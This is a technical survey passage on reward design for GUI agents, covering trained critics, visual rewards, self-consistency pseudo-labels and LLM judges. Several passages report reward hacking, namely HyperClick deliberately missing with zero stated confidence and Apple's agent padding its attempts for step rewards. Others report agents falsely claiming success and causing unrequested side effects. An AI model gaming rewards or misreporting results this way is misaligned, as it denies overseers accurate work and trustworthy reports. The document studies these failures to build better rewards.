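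The critic judges about 83% of actions correctly, which would be low for a GRPO reward. Suppose it errs equally often on right and wrong clicks, and one of eight rollouts hits the target. It would approve the hit 83% of the time and an average of 1.2 of the seven misses, so more than half of the clicks it rewarded would be wrong. Random errors would partly average out over many groups, but a consistent error, such as always approving clicks on the Month button, would encourage reward hacking.

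A critic can also judge an action after it happens. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) trains one to compare the screenshots before and after each action and estimate whether the action worked. If the critic judges that it failed, the agent can retry. Such a critic could recognize a click on a duplicate link as a success, which the box rule can't, but it requires live software instead of stored screenshots.

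Qian trained VisCritic on about 202,000 automatically labeled examples. The positives were steps from successful tasks. The negatives were screenshots paired with the wrong action or the wrong result, actions that changed nothing, and steps from failed tasks. On AndroidWorld, 87.1% of the actions VisCritic approved had succeeded.

*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) states that trained critics need expensive data and work poorly in new environments. Qian's results only partly support the second claim. VisCritic raised the score of an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL by 6.8 points on Mind2Web, which supplied some of the critic's training data. On benchmarks it had not trained on, the gain was 6.6 points for WebArena's web tasks but only 2.9 for OSWorld's desktop tasks. These gains include the effect of retrying, and they measure the agent's success rather than the critic's accuracy.

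GUI-Critic-R1, a 2025 model, judges an action before the agent carries it out. In Qian's tests, it raised the same agent's score from 14.2% to 17.4% on OSWorld, slightly more than VisCritic did, and from 22.8% to 26.5% on WebArena. Li, Wu and colleagues cite it as a critic that struggles with unfamiliar software, but its performance did not collapse in Qian's tests.

WebRL's outcome model judges a finished web task as a whole. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) lists it among models that filter recorded attempts for training. The model can identify a failed booking, but a single verdict on dozens of actions doesn't show which click went wrong.

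| System | What it judges | Training examples | Source of labels | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor's verifier | One marked point | 730,000 | Annotated boxes | Choosing a click |
| CoPC's critic | Five marked points | – | Distance to the box's center | Choosing a click |
| GUI-Shepherd | One action | 52,000 | Human annotators | Training reward and choosing an action |
| GAIA | One proposed action | 270,000 to 352,000 | Recorded actions | Choosing an action |
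| VisCritic | One completed action | 202,000 | Automatic labels | Checking an action |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | One proposed action | – | – | Checking an action |
| WebRL's outcome model | A whole task | – | – | Filtering attempts |

### Visual rewards in robotics

Robotics research compares visual and hand-written rewards more directly. A common visual reward there uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors so that matching pairs point in similar directions. The reward is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the camera image and the task description. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this reward on simulated robot-arm tasks and identified three faults.

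The main problem is weak spatial grounding. In images of five tasks taken from three camera positions, the vectors clustered by camera position instead of by task. A change of camera angle could therefore affect the reward more than the robot's actions did. The reward also rose and fell erratically while an expert controller completed a task, and descriptions often matched images of other tasks nearly as well as images of their own.

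MARVL addresses each fault separately. To separate the scene from the camera angle, the team fine-tuned the image encoder on 500 automatically collected images. The encoder had to produce one code for the scene and another for the view, so that a decoder could combine the scene from one image with the view from another.

To measure progress, MARVL splits the task into stages and finds the direction d from the starting image's vector to the goal image's vector. It then shrinks every change that doesn't lie along this direction:

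$$P_d(x) = \left(\alpha\,\frac{d\,d^T}{\lVert d\rVert^2} + (1-\alpha)\,I\right)x$$

With α = 0.9, for example, progress toward the goal keeps its full size, and movement at right angles to the goal direction shrinks to a tenth. Finally, a threshold based on scores from the first 10,000 steps suppresses the small positive rewards for irrelevant actions.

Across eight tasks with five random seeds each, MARVL learned faster than earlier rewards of this type. It matched the simulator's hand-written dense reward on tasks such as pressing a button, and exceeded it on pushing an object and opening a door. Removing the fine-tuned encoder consistently lowered performance. Removing the projection or the stages slowed learning, though the robot still succeeded in the end. Removing the threshold caused training on the button task to collapse.

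These results show that a trained visual reward can compete with a hand-written one when the task has visible stages and the score only has to track rough progress. A click has no stages, and a difference of three pixels can make it fail. Screenshots avoid the problem of camera angles, but *GUI-Actor* notes that patches of 28 × 28 pixels may represent icons under 10 × 10 pixels poorly. A reward model that processes screenshots in such patches could have trouble telling a hit on one of these icons from a near miss.

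## Rewards taken from the model's own agreement and confidence

A grounding reward can also come from the policy's own answers, without an annotated box or a separately trained judge. The idea is that a model that recognizes the Week button will usually click it, while its mistakes will scatter. GUI-RCPO, a 2025 method, rewards clicks that agree with the rest of their group. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* uses the model's most confident click as the target. Both methods save the work of drawing boxes, but they may reinforce a model's consistent errors. HyperClick, also from 2025, keeps the annotated box and also rewards the model for accurately stating how good its click is.

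### Voting over the screen

Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, describe GUI-RCPO. It has four steps for each screenshot and instruction:

1. The policy samples 16 answers.
2. Each answer adds one vote to every pixel in its region. The region is the predicted box or, if the model outputs a point, a square of 50 × 50 pixels around that point.
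3. The reward for an answer is the average number of votes per pixel in its region, divided by the highest number of votes anywhere on the screen.
4. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the policy.

With r_k as the region of answer k, |r_k| as its area and v as the number of votes for a pixel, the reward is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{|r_k|\,v_{\max}} \sum_{(x,y)\in r_k} v_{x,y}$$

Suppose the policy clicks five times at the same height, four times on the calendar's Week button (x = 1,200 to 1,250) and once on Month.

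| Click at x = | Button | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,215 | Week | 0.80 | +0.22 |
| 1,225 | Week | 0.90 | +0.66 |
| 1,225 | Week | 0.90 | +0.66 |
| 1,235 | Week | 0.85 | +0.44 |
| 1,275 | Month | 0.30 | −1.97 |

The four squares around the Week clicks all cover the strip from x = 1,210 to 1,240, so that strip has four votes, the most on the screen. The square around a click at x = 1,225 averages 3.6 votes per pixel, which is 0.90 of that maximum. The box rule would give the hits +0.5 and the miss −2, so the vote is a good substitute for the annotation here.

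The model learns nothing when its clicks are so scattered that no two squares overlap, because every pixel then has at most one vote, every answer scores 1 and all advantages are zero.

### When the majority is wrong

Now suppose that three of the five clicks land on Month, although the instruction still asks for Week.

| Click at x = | Button | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,215 | Week | 0.60 | −1.48 |
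| 1,225 | Week | 0.67 | −0.86 |
| 1,265 | Month | 0.87 | +0.98 |
| 1,275 | Month | 0.87 | +0.98 |
| 1,285 | Month | 0.80 | +0.37 |

Under the box rule, both Week clicks would get +1.22. Here GRPO makes them less likely, even though the vote was as close as possible and the rewards differ by less than 0.3.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), a paper on majority voting, points out that GRPO amplifies weak majorities. When answers score 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise, each matching answer gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of the group that matches. That is 0.38 when 14 of 16 answers agree, but 1.73 when only four do. The paper proposes rewarding agreement only when one answer clearly leads.

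A wrong majority also strengthens itself because each update makes the wrong answer more common in the next group of sampled answers, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

More samples don't solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a case with two possible answers, of which the model gives the correct one with probability ρ. The chance that a vote among m samples differs from the answer the model prefers is at most

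$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

This shrinks quickly as m grows, but a larger m only makes the vote reflect the model's preference more reliably. If the policy clicks Month 60% of the time and Week 40%, Month wins the majority vote 68% of the time with five samples, 79% with 15 and 98% with 101.

The experiments used math and knowledge questions instead of screens. Ordinary majority-vote training raised accuracy in 23 of 30 combinations of model and test, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. In the worst case without a collapse, a small model's score on a math test fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

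In *SafeGround*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2026) measured how well agreement predicts a correct click in GUI grounding. They sampled ten clicks per item from six models on ScreenSpot-Pro and scored how widely the clicks scattered. Wrong answers had a higher scatter score than right ones in 63 to 82% of comparisons, depending on the model, against 50% expected by chance. The result was weakest for GTA1-7B, which was trained with the box rule. Agreement is a useful signal on average, but some models repeat their wrong clicks almost as consistently as their right ones.

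### What 1,272 unlabeled items achieved

Du and colleagues trained on the 1,272 items of ScreenSpot-v2 without using the boxes. They sampled 16 answers per item in each of two passes, about 41,000 rollouts in total, on eight A100 GPUs. The table compares the untrained model, the untrained model with each click chosen by a vote among 64 samples, and the GUI-RCPO-trained model with a single answer per click.

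| Model | Test | Untrained (%) | Voting only (%) | GUI-RCPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ScreenSpot-v2 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ScreenSpot-v2 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | ScreenSpot-v2 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 20.2 | 23.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 19.8 | 24.0 | 25.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 40.9 | 41.2 | 41.4 |

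The AAAI version (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which has the same title, summarizes the gains as 3 to 6%. That range fits the two general models better than UI-TARS, which was already trained to click and gained less than a point. The trained models mostly match or beat the vote used to supervise them, and they don't need to sample 64 answers for every click.

The ScreenSpot-v2 scores come from the same screens the models trained on. ScreenSpot-Pro is a fairer test because the method did not use its screens for training, but the starting scores there are low. Even after training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored below some of the results other papers report for it without training, so part of its gain may come from the prompt, as with GUI-R1.

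Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a model that already has some ability to recognize the target. The method can refine imprecise answers but can't fix ones that are unrelated to the instruction.

### Choosing a pseudo-label by token confidence

The method in *Learning from Reliable Negatives* replaces the vote with a single pseudo-label, the click whose coordinates the model wrote most confidently. The basic version is called Confidence-Anchored Learning (CAL):

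1. The policy samples 16 answers.
2. For each answer, the method averages the probabilities p₁ to pₖ that the policy assigned to its k coordinate tokens:

$$c = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k}{k}$$

3. The click with the highest average becomes the pseudo-label.
4. A click scores 1 if it lies within 0.05 of the pseudo-label, measured in fractions of the screen's width and height, and 0 otherwise.

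The average leaves out formatting and description tokens because the model usually gives them a high probability. On ScreenSpot-v2, 78.1% of them had a probability above 0.9, while 71.5% of coordinate tokens were below 0.6. With 12 samples, coordinate confidence selected a correct click for 83.9% of items, so about one pseudo-label in six was still wrong. Confidence over the whole answer was correct for 78.6%, majority voting for 80.9% and random choice for 75.9%.

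Even when the pseudo-label is correct, a click near it can be wrong. On a 1,920 × 1,080 screen, the threshold of 0.05 extends 96 pixels to the left and right. If the pseudo-label is at the center of the Week button, clicks at the centers of the Day and Month buttons, 50 pixels away, also score 1.

Clicks far from the pseudo-label are much more reliably wrong than nearby clicks are right, because most of the screen is not the target. Suppose the pseudo-label is correct for 60% of items, the targets are small and every item has the same number of distant clicks. When the pseudo-label is correct, all the distant clicks are wrong. When it is incorrect, perhaps one distant click in ten hits the real target. Then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96% of distant clicks are wrong, while at most about 60% of nearby clicks are right.

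The second version, Confidence-Anchored Negative Learning (CANL), therefore trains only on the eight clicks farthest from the pseudo-label and sets the advantage of every nearby click to zero. In the paper's check against the real boxes, more than 95% of the clicks that CANL penalized were wrong. CAL's scores, which also cover nearby clicks, were right only about half the time.

The remaining errors can do disproportionate harm. If the pseudo-label is on the wrong button and only one rollout clicks the right one, across the screen, CANL penalizes the only correct click. Lowering the probability of distant clicks also raises the probability of the others, including those around a wrong pseudo-label. This may be why CANL's clicks clustered around the pseudo-label even more than CAL's did.

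| Model | Test | Untrained (%) | CAL (%) | CANL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ScreenSpot-v2 | 82.1 | 88.9 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ScreenSpot-v2 | 88.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 16.1 | 32.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 24.9 | 32.7 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | UI-Vision | 12.0 | 17.2 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-Vision | 15.0 | 18.6 | 20.1 |

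CANL leads on the two harder benchmarks, as predicted, but by at most 1.5 points. The paper also gives two ScreenSpot-Pro scores for what appears to be the same CAL setting, 32.1% and 33.2%, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

Each model in the table trained on the screens of the benchmark it was tested on. The method also worked with training screens from a separate dataset. After training on 5,000 unlabeled items from that dataset, the smaller model scored 32.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro with CAL and 33.4% with CANL.

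### Why a dense reward magnifies an error in the target

SE-GUI's distance reward beat a binary reward by 4.2 points when the boxes were correct, but the binary reward did better with pseudo-labels. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* compares three rewards on ScreenSpot-v2 over 159 training steps, or one pass through the data.

| Reward | Step 50 (%) | Step 100 (%) | Step 159 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
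| Binary | 87.6 | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| Distance to the pseudo-label | 87.7 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| Overlap with a region around the pseudo-label | 87.1 | 87.4 | 87.7 |

The model trained with the distance reward at first did as well as the one trained with the binary reward, but then dropped 2.5 points while the other kept improving. It still finished above the untrained model's 82.1%.

A small error in the pseudo-label can make a distance-based reward favor a wrong click. Suppose the pseudo-label is at x = 1,245, on the Week button but close to its right edge. Seven rollouts click the button's center at 1,225, and one clicks Month at 1,253. All eight are within the threshold, so a binary reward gives each of them 1 and the policy doesn't change. A distance-based reward scores the Month click highest because it is 8 pixels from the pseudo-label, while the correct clicks are 20 pixels away. GRPO then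 gives the Month click an advantage of +2.65 and each correct click −0.38.

The same mechanism makes a badly misplaced pseudo-label more harmful. Once every rollout is within the threshold, the binary reward provides no training signal, but a distance reward still favors the click closest to the wrong point. GRPO amplifies even tiny differences in that reward.

Misplaced pseudo-labels tend to be far off. In the paper's measurements, correct pseudo-labels lay within about 0.02 of the target's center, while wrong ones stayed about 0.40 away throughout training. The model became more confident in both, so its confidence doesn't show when it is training on a mistake.

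### How many labels this saves

The table compares models that all started from Qwen2.5-VL. The label-free CANL models trained on ScreenSpot-Pro's own screens, which the others did not.

| Model | Annotated boxes used in training | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-RCPO, 3B | 0 | 24.7 |
| CANL, 3B | 0 | 32.7 |
| GUI-G1-3B | 17,000 | 37.1 |
| GUI-RCPO, 7B | 0 | 25.9 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 3,000 | 31.3 |
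| CANL, 7B | 0 | 33.8 |
| SE-GUI, 7B | 3,018 | 47.3 |

CANL uses no labeled boxes and does slightly better than GUI-R1, but SE-GUI, which uses about 3,000, is 13.5 points ahead. SE-GUI also filtered its data and trained for longer, so the labels may not explain the whole difference, but a few thousand good boxes still seem to help a lot.

The training data also still takes some human work. A person or program has to write an instruction for each screenshot, as ScreenSpot's annotators did. Developers also need some labeled items to notice when training starts to lower accuracy, since the reward can still rise.

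### HyperClick's reward for stated confidence

HyperClick saves no boxes. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on about 50,000 labeled examples with 16 H100 GPUs. Its purpose is to let an agent recognize a doubtful click before making it. The model writes a point followed by a confidence ĉ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

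$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{hit}} + 1 - (\hat{c} - \bar{C})^2$$

The target confidence C̄ is 0 for a miss. For a hit, it follows the same bell shape as GUI-G²'s point term, with σ equal to a quarter of the box's width horizontally and a quarter of its height vertically. It is 1 at the center and 0.14 at the middle of an edge.

The table shows the reward for several correctly formatted answers to the Week instruction, all at the height of the button's center.

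| Click at x = | Stated confidence | Target confidence | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,225 (center of Week) | 0.9 | 1.00 | 2.99 |
| 1,247 (edge of Week) | 0.9 | 0.21 | 2.53 |
| 1,253 (Month) | 0.9 | 0 | 1.19 |
| 1,253 (Month) | 0.1 | 0 | 1.99 |

A correctly formatted hit scores at least 2 and a miss at most 2, so the model can't gain by missing on purpose. When Zhang and colleagues used the confidence term without the other two, the model learned to hack the reward by clicking in the wrong place and stating a confidence of 0, and accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 fell to 2.1%.

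HyperClick tests stated confidence with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the error was 0.249 for HyperClick-7B, 0.481 for UI-TARS-1.5, 0.589 for UI-TARS-7B and 0.631 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. HyperClick-7B is much less overconfident than the other models, but its confidence is still off by about 25 percentage points on average.

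Part of the remaining error may come from the confidence target, which measures how central a click is, not how likely it is to be right. If a model always clicked inside the box but spread its clicks evenly over it, the reward would train it to state an average confidence of about 0.36. Zhang and colleagues say they don't intend the target as an absolute probability. They also tried a target of 1 for every hit, which would reward stating the true chance of success, but accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 was 92.7%, compared with 93.7% for the centrality-based target.

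The calibration error also doesn't show whether confidence separates right clicks from wrong ones. A model that is right half the time and always outputs a confidence of 0.5 has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which clicks to trust.

Adding the confidence term to the format and hit rewards raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 from 92.3% to 93.7%, a gain small enough that a different random seed could produce it.

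An agent can use a confidence score to pass doubtful clicks to another model. SafeGround samples ten clicks and passes the task on if their scatter exceeds a threshold set on labeled examples. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the grounding model Holo1.5-7B scored 52.4% alone and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.3%. Together they scored 58.7%, with Gemini handling the cases where Holo's clicks were too scattered. HyperClick outputs a confidence score with a single answer, which takes less compute than sampling ten. Using agreement this way also avoids GUI-RCPO's feedback loop, because a confident mistake causes one wrong click but doesn't change the model.

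## LLM judges that look at screenshots

GUI-RCPO's reward can only reinforce what the policy already tends to do. An LLM judge prompted to assess the agent's screenshots provides a separate assessment, and it needs no annotated box or further training. Developers mostly use such judges for whole tasks that can't be graded with a box, such as backing up a folder of emails.

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent with one of these judges. Given a computer in a random starting state, GPT-4o generates ten tasks at a time. The agent attempts each task 64 times, and the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open vision-language model (a language model that also reads images), scores each attempt 1 or 0. GRPO then applies each attempt's advantage to every action in it, including any bad clicks.

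### How ZeroGUI scores an attempt

The prompt tells the judge to work in this order:

1. Describe what the screen should look like if the task succeeds.
2. Describe each screenshot and what changed in it.
3. Decide whether the last screen meets every demand in the instruction.
4. Give a score of 1 or 0. If the agent completes the task and then undoes it, the score is 0.

The judge sees every screenshot, because for some tasks the last one doesn't clearly show whether the agent succeeded. It does not see what the agent wrote, because agents sometimes claim success after failing, which can mislead the judge. It scores each attempt four times with random sampling, and the reward is 1 only if all four verdicts are 1.

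To test these choices, Yang and colleagues labeled a random set of attempts by hand. They measured precision P, the share of approved attempts that had really succeeded, and recall R, the share of successful attempts that the judge approved. For every 100 successful attempts, the number of failed ones that the judge also approves is

$$100\,R\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)$$

They then trained a separate agent with each version of the judge and tested it on the browser, email and video-player tasks in OSWorld. The source gives no success rate for the first version.

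| What the judge sees | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Failures approved per 100 successes | Agent's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 47.5 | 40.4 | 45 | – |
| All screenshots | 53.7 | 61.7 | 53 | 25.6 |
| All screenshots and the agent's text | 44.3 | 74.5 | 94 | 24.0 |
| All screenshots, four votes | 61.5 | 51.1 | 32 | 27.2 |

With the agent's text, the judge approved 13 more of every 100 successes, but also about 40 more failures.

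Voting removed about 40% of the false approvals. If the four verdicts were independent, a judge with 61.7% recall would approve a success all four times only 14% of the time. Recall fell only to 51.1%, so the judge mostly repeats its first verdict, whether or not it is correct.

### Why false positives do more harm

Yang and colleagues argue that false positives harm training more than false negatives, because a positive reward gives the policy more specific guidance than a negative one. Their results fit this argument, since the most precise judge produced the best of the three agents and the judge with the highest recall produced the worst. But each agent scored only 1.6 points above the next, and repeated tests of a single agent on all of OSWorld had a standard deviation of up to 1.3 points.

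The way GRPO calculates advantages supports the argument when successes are rare. ZeroGUI discards any group in which every attempt gets the same score. If all 64 attempts fail and the judge approves one, the group is kept and the approved failure gets an advantage of √63, or about 7.9. If the judge misses the only success in a group, ZeroGUI drops the group and the policy only loses one chance to learn. On easy tasks, rejecting a success is the more harmful error. If all 64 attempts succeed and the judge rejects one, that attempt gets an advantage of about −7.9.

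Training with this imperfect judge still raised agents' success rates. On OSWorld's 369 tasks, UI-TARS-7B improved from 17.7% to 20.2%, and Aguvis-7B, a weaker agent, improved from 3.0% to 4.9%. Part of the training used the test tasks, though not their official success checks.

Thirty of the OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the agent should say so. Judging from the published scores, UI-TARS recognized about 27 of them before training and 21 afterward, a decline that the average doesn't show. Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives may have made the agent overconfident, and that the judge knew too little about specific programs to recognize an impossible task.

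### How often newer judges are wrong

The largest test of newer judges is *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tests 27 models on 1,019 attempts at web, phone, Windows and Ubuntu tasks. Three people labeled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The paper ranks the models by accuracy, the share of correct verdicts. It also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes approved and the share of failures rejected. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50% on balanced accuracy.

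Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest plain accuracy, at 89.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest balanced accuracy, at 90.2%. The median balanced accuracy was 84.9%. The newest models tested date from May 2026, so later ones may do better.

Most of the judges' errors were wrong approvals, which outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all judges and by about two to one among the strongest. Qwen3-VL-30B approved 99.8% of successful attempts but also 54% of failed ones. On a subset of 284 hard attempts, the best balanced accuracy was 69.7%.

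In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 59 tasks on a real phone, before and after training, then checked all 118 verdicts from the judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, by hand. The judge got 12 wrong (10.2%), approving eight failed attempts and rejecting four successful ones. GPT-5.4 also made 12 errors, some of them on different attempts. Qwen3.6-Plus made no errors on 30 further attempts that failed in obvious ways.

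In *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office work across several programs, Qwen3-VL-Plus agreed closely with two human annotators on 100 tasks. The paper reports this as Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa was 0.867 on 518 intermediate checkpoints and 0.827 on the final verdicts.

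### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from the units. The published rates for the other two tests can be converted to an approximate kappa.

| Test | Judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| WindowsWorld, checkpoints | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.87 |
| WindowsWorld, final verdicts | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.83 |
| MobileGym | Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.80 |
| OSReward, best balanced accuracy | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 |
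| OSReward, median balanced accuracy | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.70 |
| OSReward, a larger Qwen model | Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.50 |

A 10% error rate and a kappa of 0.8 thus indicate about the same performance. The low result for Qwen3-VL-235B is more surprising, because WindowsWorld used a model from the same family. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in what the judges are asked. WindowsWorld's judge checks specific, human-verified conditions, such as whether the target file is open, while OSReward's judges must decide for themselves what counts as success.

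The attempts also differ in how hard they are to judge. The best agent in WindowsWorld completes only about 20% of tasks, so many failures may be easy to spot. OSReward's hard subset comes mostly from attempts that the human annotators disagreed on.

A judge's precision depends on how often the agent succeeds, so ZeroGUI's judge isn't necessarily worse than the others, even though its precision is much lower than any of these figures. Claude Opus 4.6 approved 92.7% of the successes in OSReward and 12.3% of the failures. At those rates, 88% of its approvals are correct if half of all attempts succeed, but only 46% if one in ten does. Even this judge would give most of its positive rewards to failures when a policy is just starting to learn a hard task.

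Sun and colleagues also found that removing the agent's text lowered judges' accuracy by 7.2 points on average, which seems to contradict ZeroGUI. Their judges are given only the last five screenshots of attempts that can run to 100 steps, so the text is often the only record of what happened earlier. ZeroGUI's judge is given every screenshot. Removing the agent's reasoning but keeping its list of actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, so a judge probably doesn't need most of the agent's claims.

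A majority vote among the top three models was only about one point more accurate than the best model alone, because strong judges tend to misjudge the same attempts.

### When correct verdicts add up to a bad reward

A judge can be right about every step and still train the wrong behavior if its scores are combined badly. Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues had this problem at Apple when they trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on live iOS apps (*Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*, 2026).

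Two LLM judges evaluated the agent. After every action, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the screenshots taken before and after and decided whether the agent had made progress. At the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro read the last three screenshots, the list of actions and the earlier verdicts, and decided whether the agent had finished the task.

In the first version, each approved step earned 1 point, finishing the task earned 10, and nothing earned a negative score. An attempt could last 30 steps, so an agent that made 30 plausible moves without finishing could earn 30 points, while one that finished in six steps earned 16. In a GRPO group with two attempts of each kind, the finished attempts would get an advantage of −1. The agent learned to prolong its attempts to collect more step rewards.

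The revised reward halves the value of a step for every step of delay but keeps the final reward at full value. The return from step t onward is

$$R_T + \sum_{k=t}^{T}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-t} r_k$$

where r_k is the reward for step k and R_T is the reward at the end.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Approved step | +1 |
| Rejected step | 0 |
| Empty or cut-off plan | −1 |
| Acting after the task is complete | −2 |
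| Finishing the task and saying so | +2 |
| Stopping at an unavoidable barrier, such as a paywall | +0.5 |
| Running out of steps | −0.75 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished | −1 |
| Ending with unreadable output | −2 |

Step rewards now add up to at most 2. The first action of the six-step success has a return of 1.97 + 2 = 3.97, while the first action of the 30-step attempt has a return of 2 − 0.75 = 1.25.

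Duan and colleagues also replaced GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model to predict the return at each step and uses the difference between the actual and predicted returns as the advantage. Because the algorithm and the rewards both changed, the experiments don't isolate the effect of the new reward values, but they do compare PPO with and without step rewards after the same number of updates.

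| Training | UINavBench (%) | iOSWorld (%) | AndroidWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 16.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| PPO, final reward only | 21.6 | 7.5 | 19.8 |
| PPO, step and final rewards | 32.4 | 2.3 | 32.8 |

The AndroidWorld result is the most convincing because code checks success there, so the agent can't score higher by fooling a judge, and because the reinforcement learning used no Android apps. UINavBench and iOSWorld instead use a vision-language model to grade results. On iOSWorld, which has 133 tasks in synthetic apps, the agent completed about three tasks with the step rewards, down from six originally.

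A separate grounding model turned each planned step into coordinates. Duan and colleagues kept it fixed because they consider supervised fine-tuning sufficient for grounding, so this training did not teach the agent to click more accurately.

### Letting the judge look for more evidence

Sometimes the screenshots simply don't contain the answer. If the instruction is to take two photos, the camera app may look the same after one photo as after two. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ProRe*, let the judge find out by using the phone:

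1. A general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, works out what should be true after a success and writes a checking task, such as finding the newly taken photos.
2. Once the first agent has finished, a second agent carries out the checking task in the same interface.
3. The second agent summarizes both the original attempt and what it found as short claims.
4. Gemini discards irrelevant claims, compares the rest and gives a score of 1 or 0.

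Checking whether a task was done is easier for an agent than doing the task. On AndroidWorld, Dai and colleagues' checking agent completed 66.7% of checking tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, compared with 53.6% of ordinary tasks in 14.7 steps. When the agent doesn't complete a check, which happened a third of the time, the judge has to decide with incomplete evidence.

Across three agents on AndroidWorld, ProRe's verdicts matched the benchmark's own code 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the recorded attempt. In a test of ProRe's separate parts, the checking steps above cut false positives from 7.7% to 3.4% of all attempts. Letting the judge follow up with further checking tasks cut them to 2.6%. On 100 desktop tasks, the gain in accuracy was smaller, from 88% to 92%.

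Agents have so far used ProRe's verdicts to decide when to retry a task, and one agent's success rate rose from 56.5% to 67.2%. Dai and colleagues left using ProRe as a training reward to future work.

Some errors are difficult for a judge to find from screenshots because it would have to know where to look. For example, an agent may complete a task but also send a message that nobody asked for. Wu and colleagues can detect such side effects because their simulated phone stores its whole state as data, so code can compare it before and after each attempt. The agents they tested caused unexpected changes in 4.7 to 14.5% of attempts.

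### Judging a single click

To grade a single click on a stored screenshot, an LLM judge has to solve the grounding problem itself. For a click at x = 1,253 for "switch to weekly view", it must find the Week button and detect that the click is three pixels past its edge. If the judge shrinks a 5,120-pixel-wide screenshot to 1,280 pixels, that gap becomes less than one pixel.

Zhang and colleagues, whose ConClick method trains models to avoid specific wrong elements, gave a judge an easier question. They took 500 cases in which a grounding model had clicked the wrong element according to the annotation. For each case, they gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the instruction, a clean screenshot, a marked copy and a zoomed view, with the annotated target boxed in green and the clicked element in red. The judge had to choose whether the green box, the red box, both or neither matched the instruction, and it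 chose only the green box in 94% of cases.

They used a similar prompt to screen their training data. The prompt told the judge that the annotation could be wrong and allowed it to answer that the evidence was insufficient. A pair stayed in the data only if the judge accepted the annotated target and rejected the other element.

These verdicts don't show how well Gemini would grade clicks during training, because it compared two outlined elements, one of which was the annotated answer. A reward for unlabeled screens would have to work from the click alone. Zhang and colleagues had people check 100 of the automatically identified wrong clicks, and 92 were indeed wrong, but this tested the software that located the elements, not Gemini's verdicts. The 94% therefore doesn't measure Gemini's accuracy, and it doesn't cover near misses that land on the background.

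The other evidence gives little reason to expect LLM judges to grade precisely. CoPC found that general models easily reject random points but struggle to reject a grounding model's own mistakes. In OSReward, removing the red marker that showed where the agent had clicked did not reduce the judges' accuracy, so they seem to rely little on the click's exact position. On OSReward's hard subset, the judges caught failures caused by misreading the screen less often than planning failures.

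Like VisCritic, Apple's step judge compares screenshots from before and after an action. Such a judge can detect a change, such as a monthly view opening, without locating the edge of any button, but it needs live software, as does grading a click by executing it.

### The price of a verdict

Wu and colleagues estimate that judging one phone task takes about 29,800 input tokens, including the screenshots, and 924 output tokens. That costs about 9 cents with GPT-5.4 and 1 cent with Qwen3.6-Plus. Judging 100 GRPO updates of 96 attempts each would cost about $850 or $100, respectively. Code that reads the simulator's state can judge the same tasks with no API cost.

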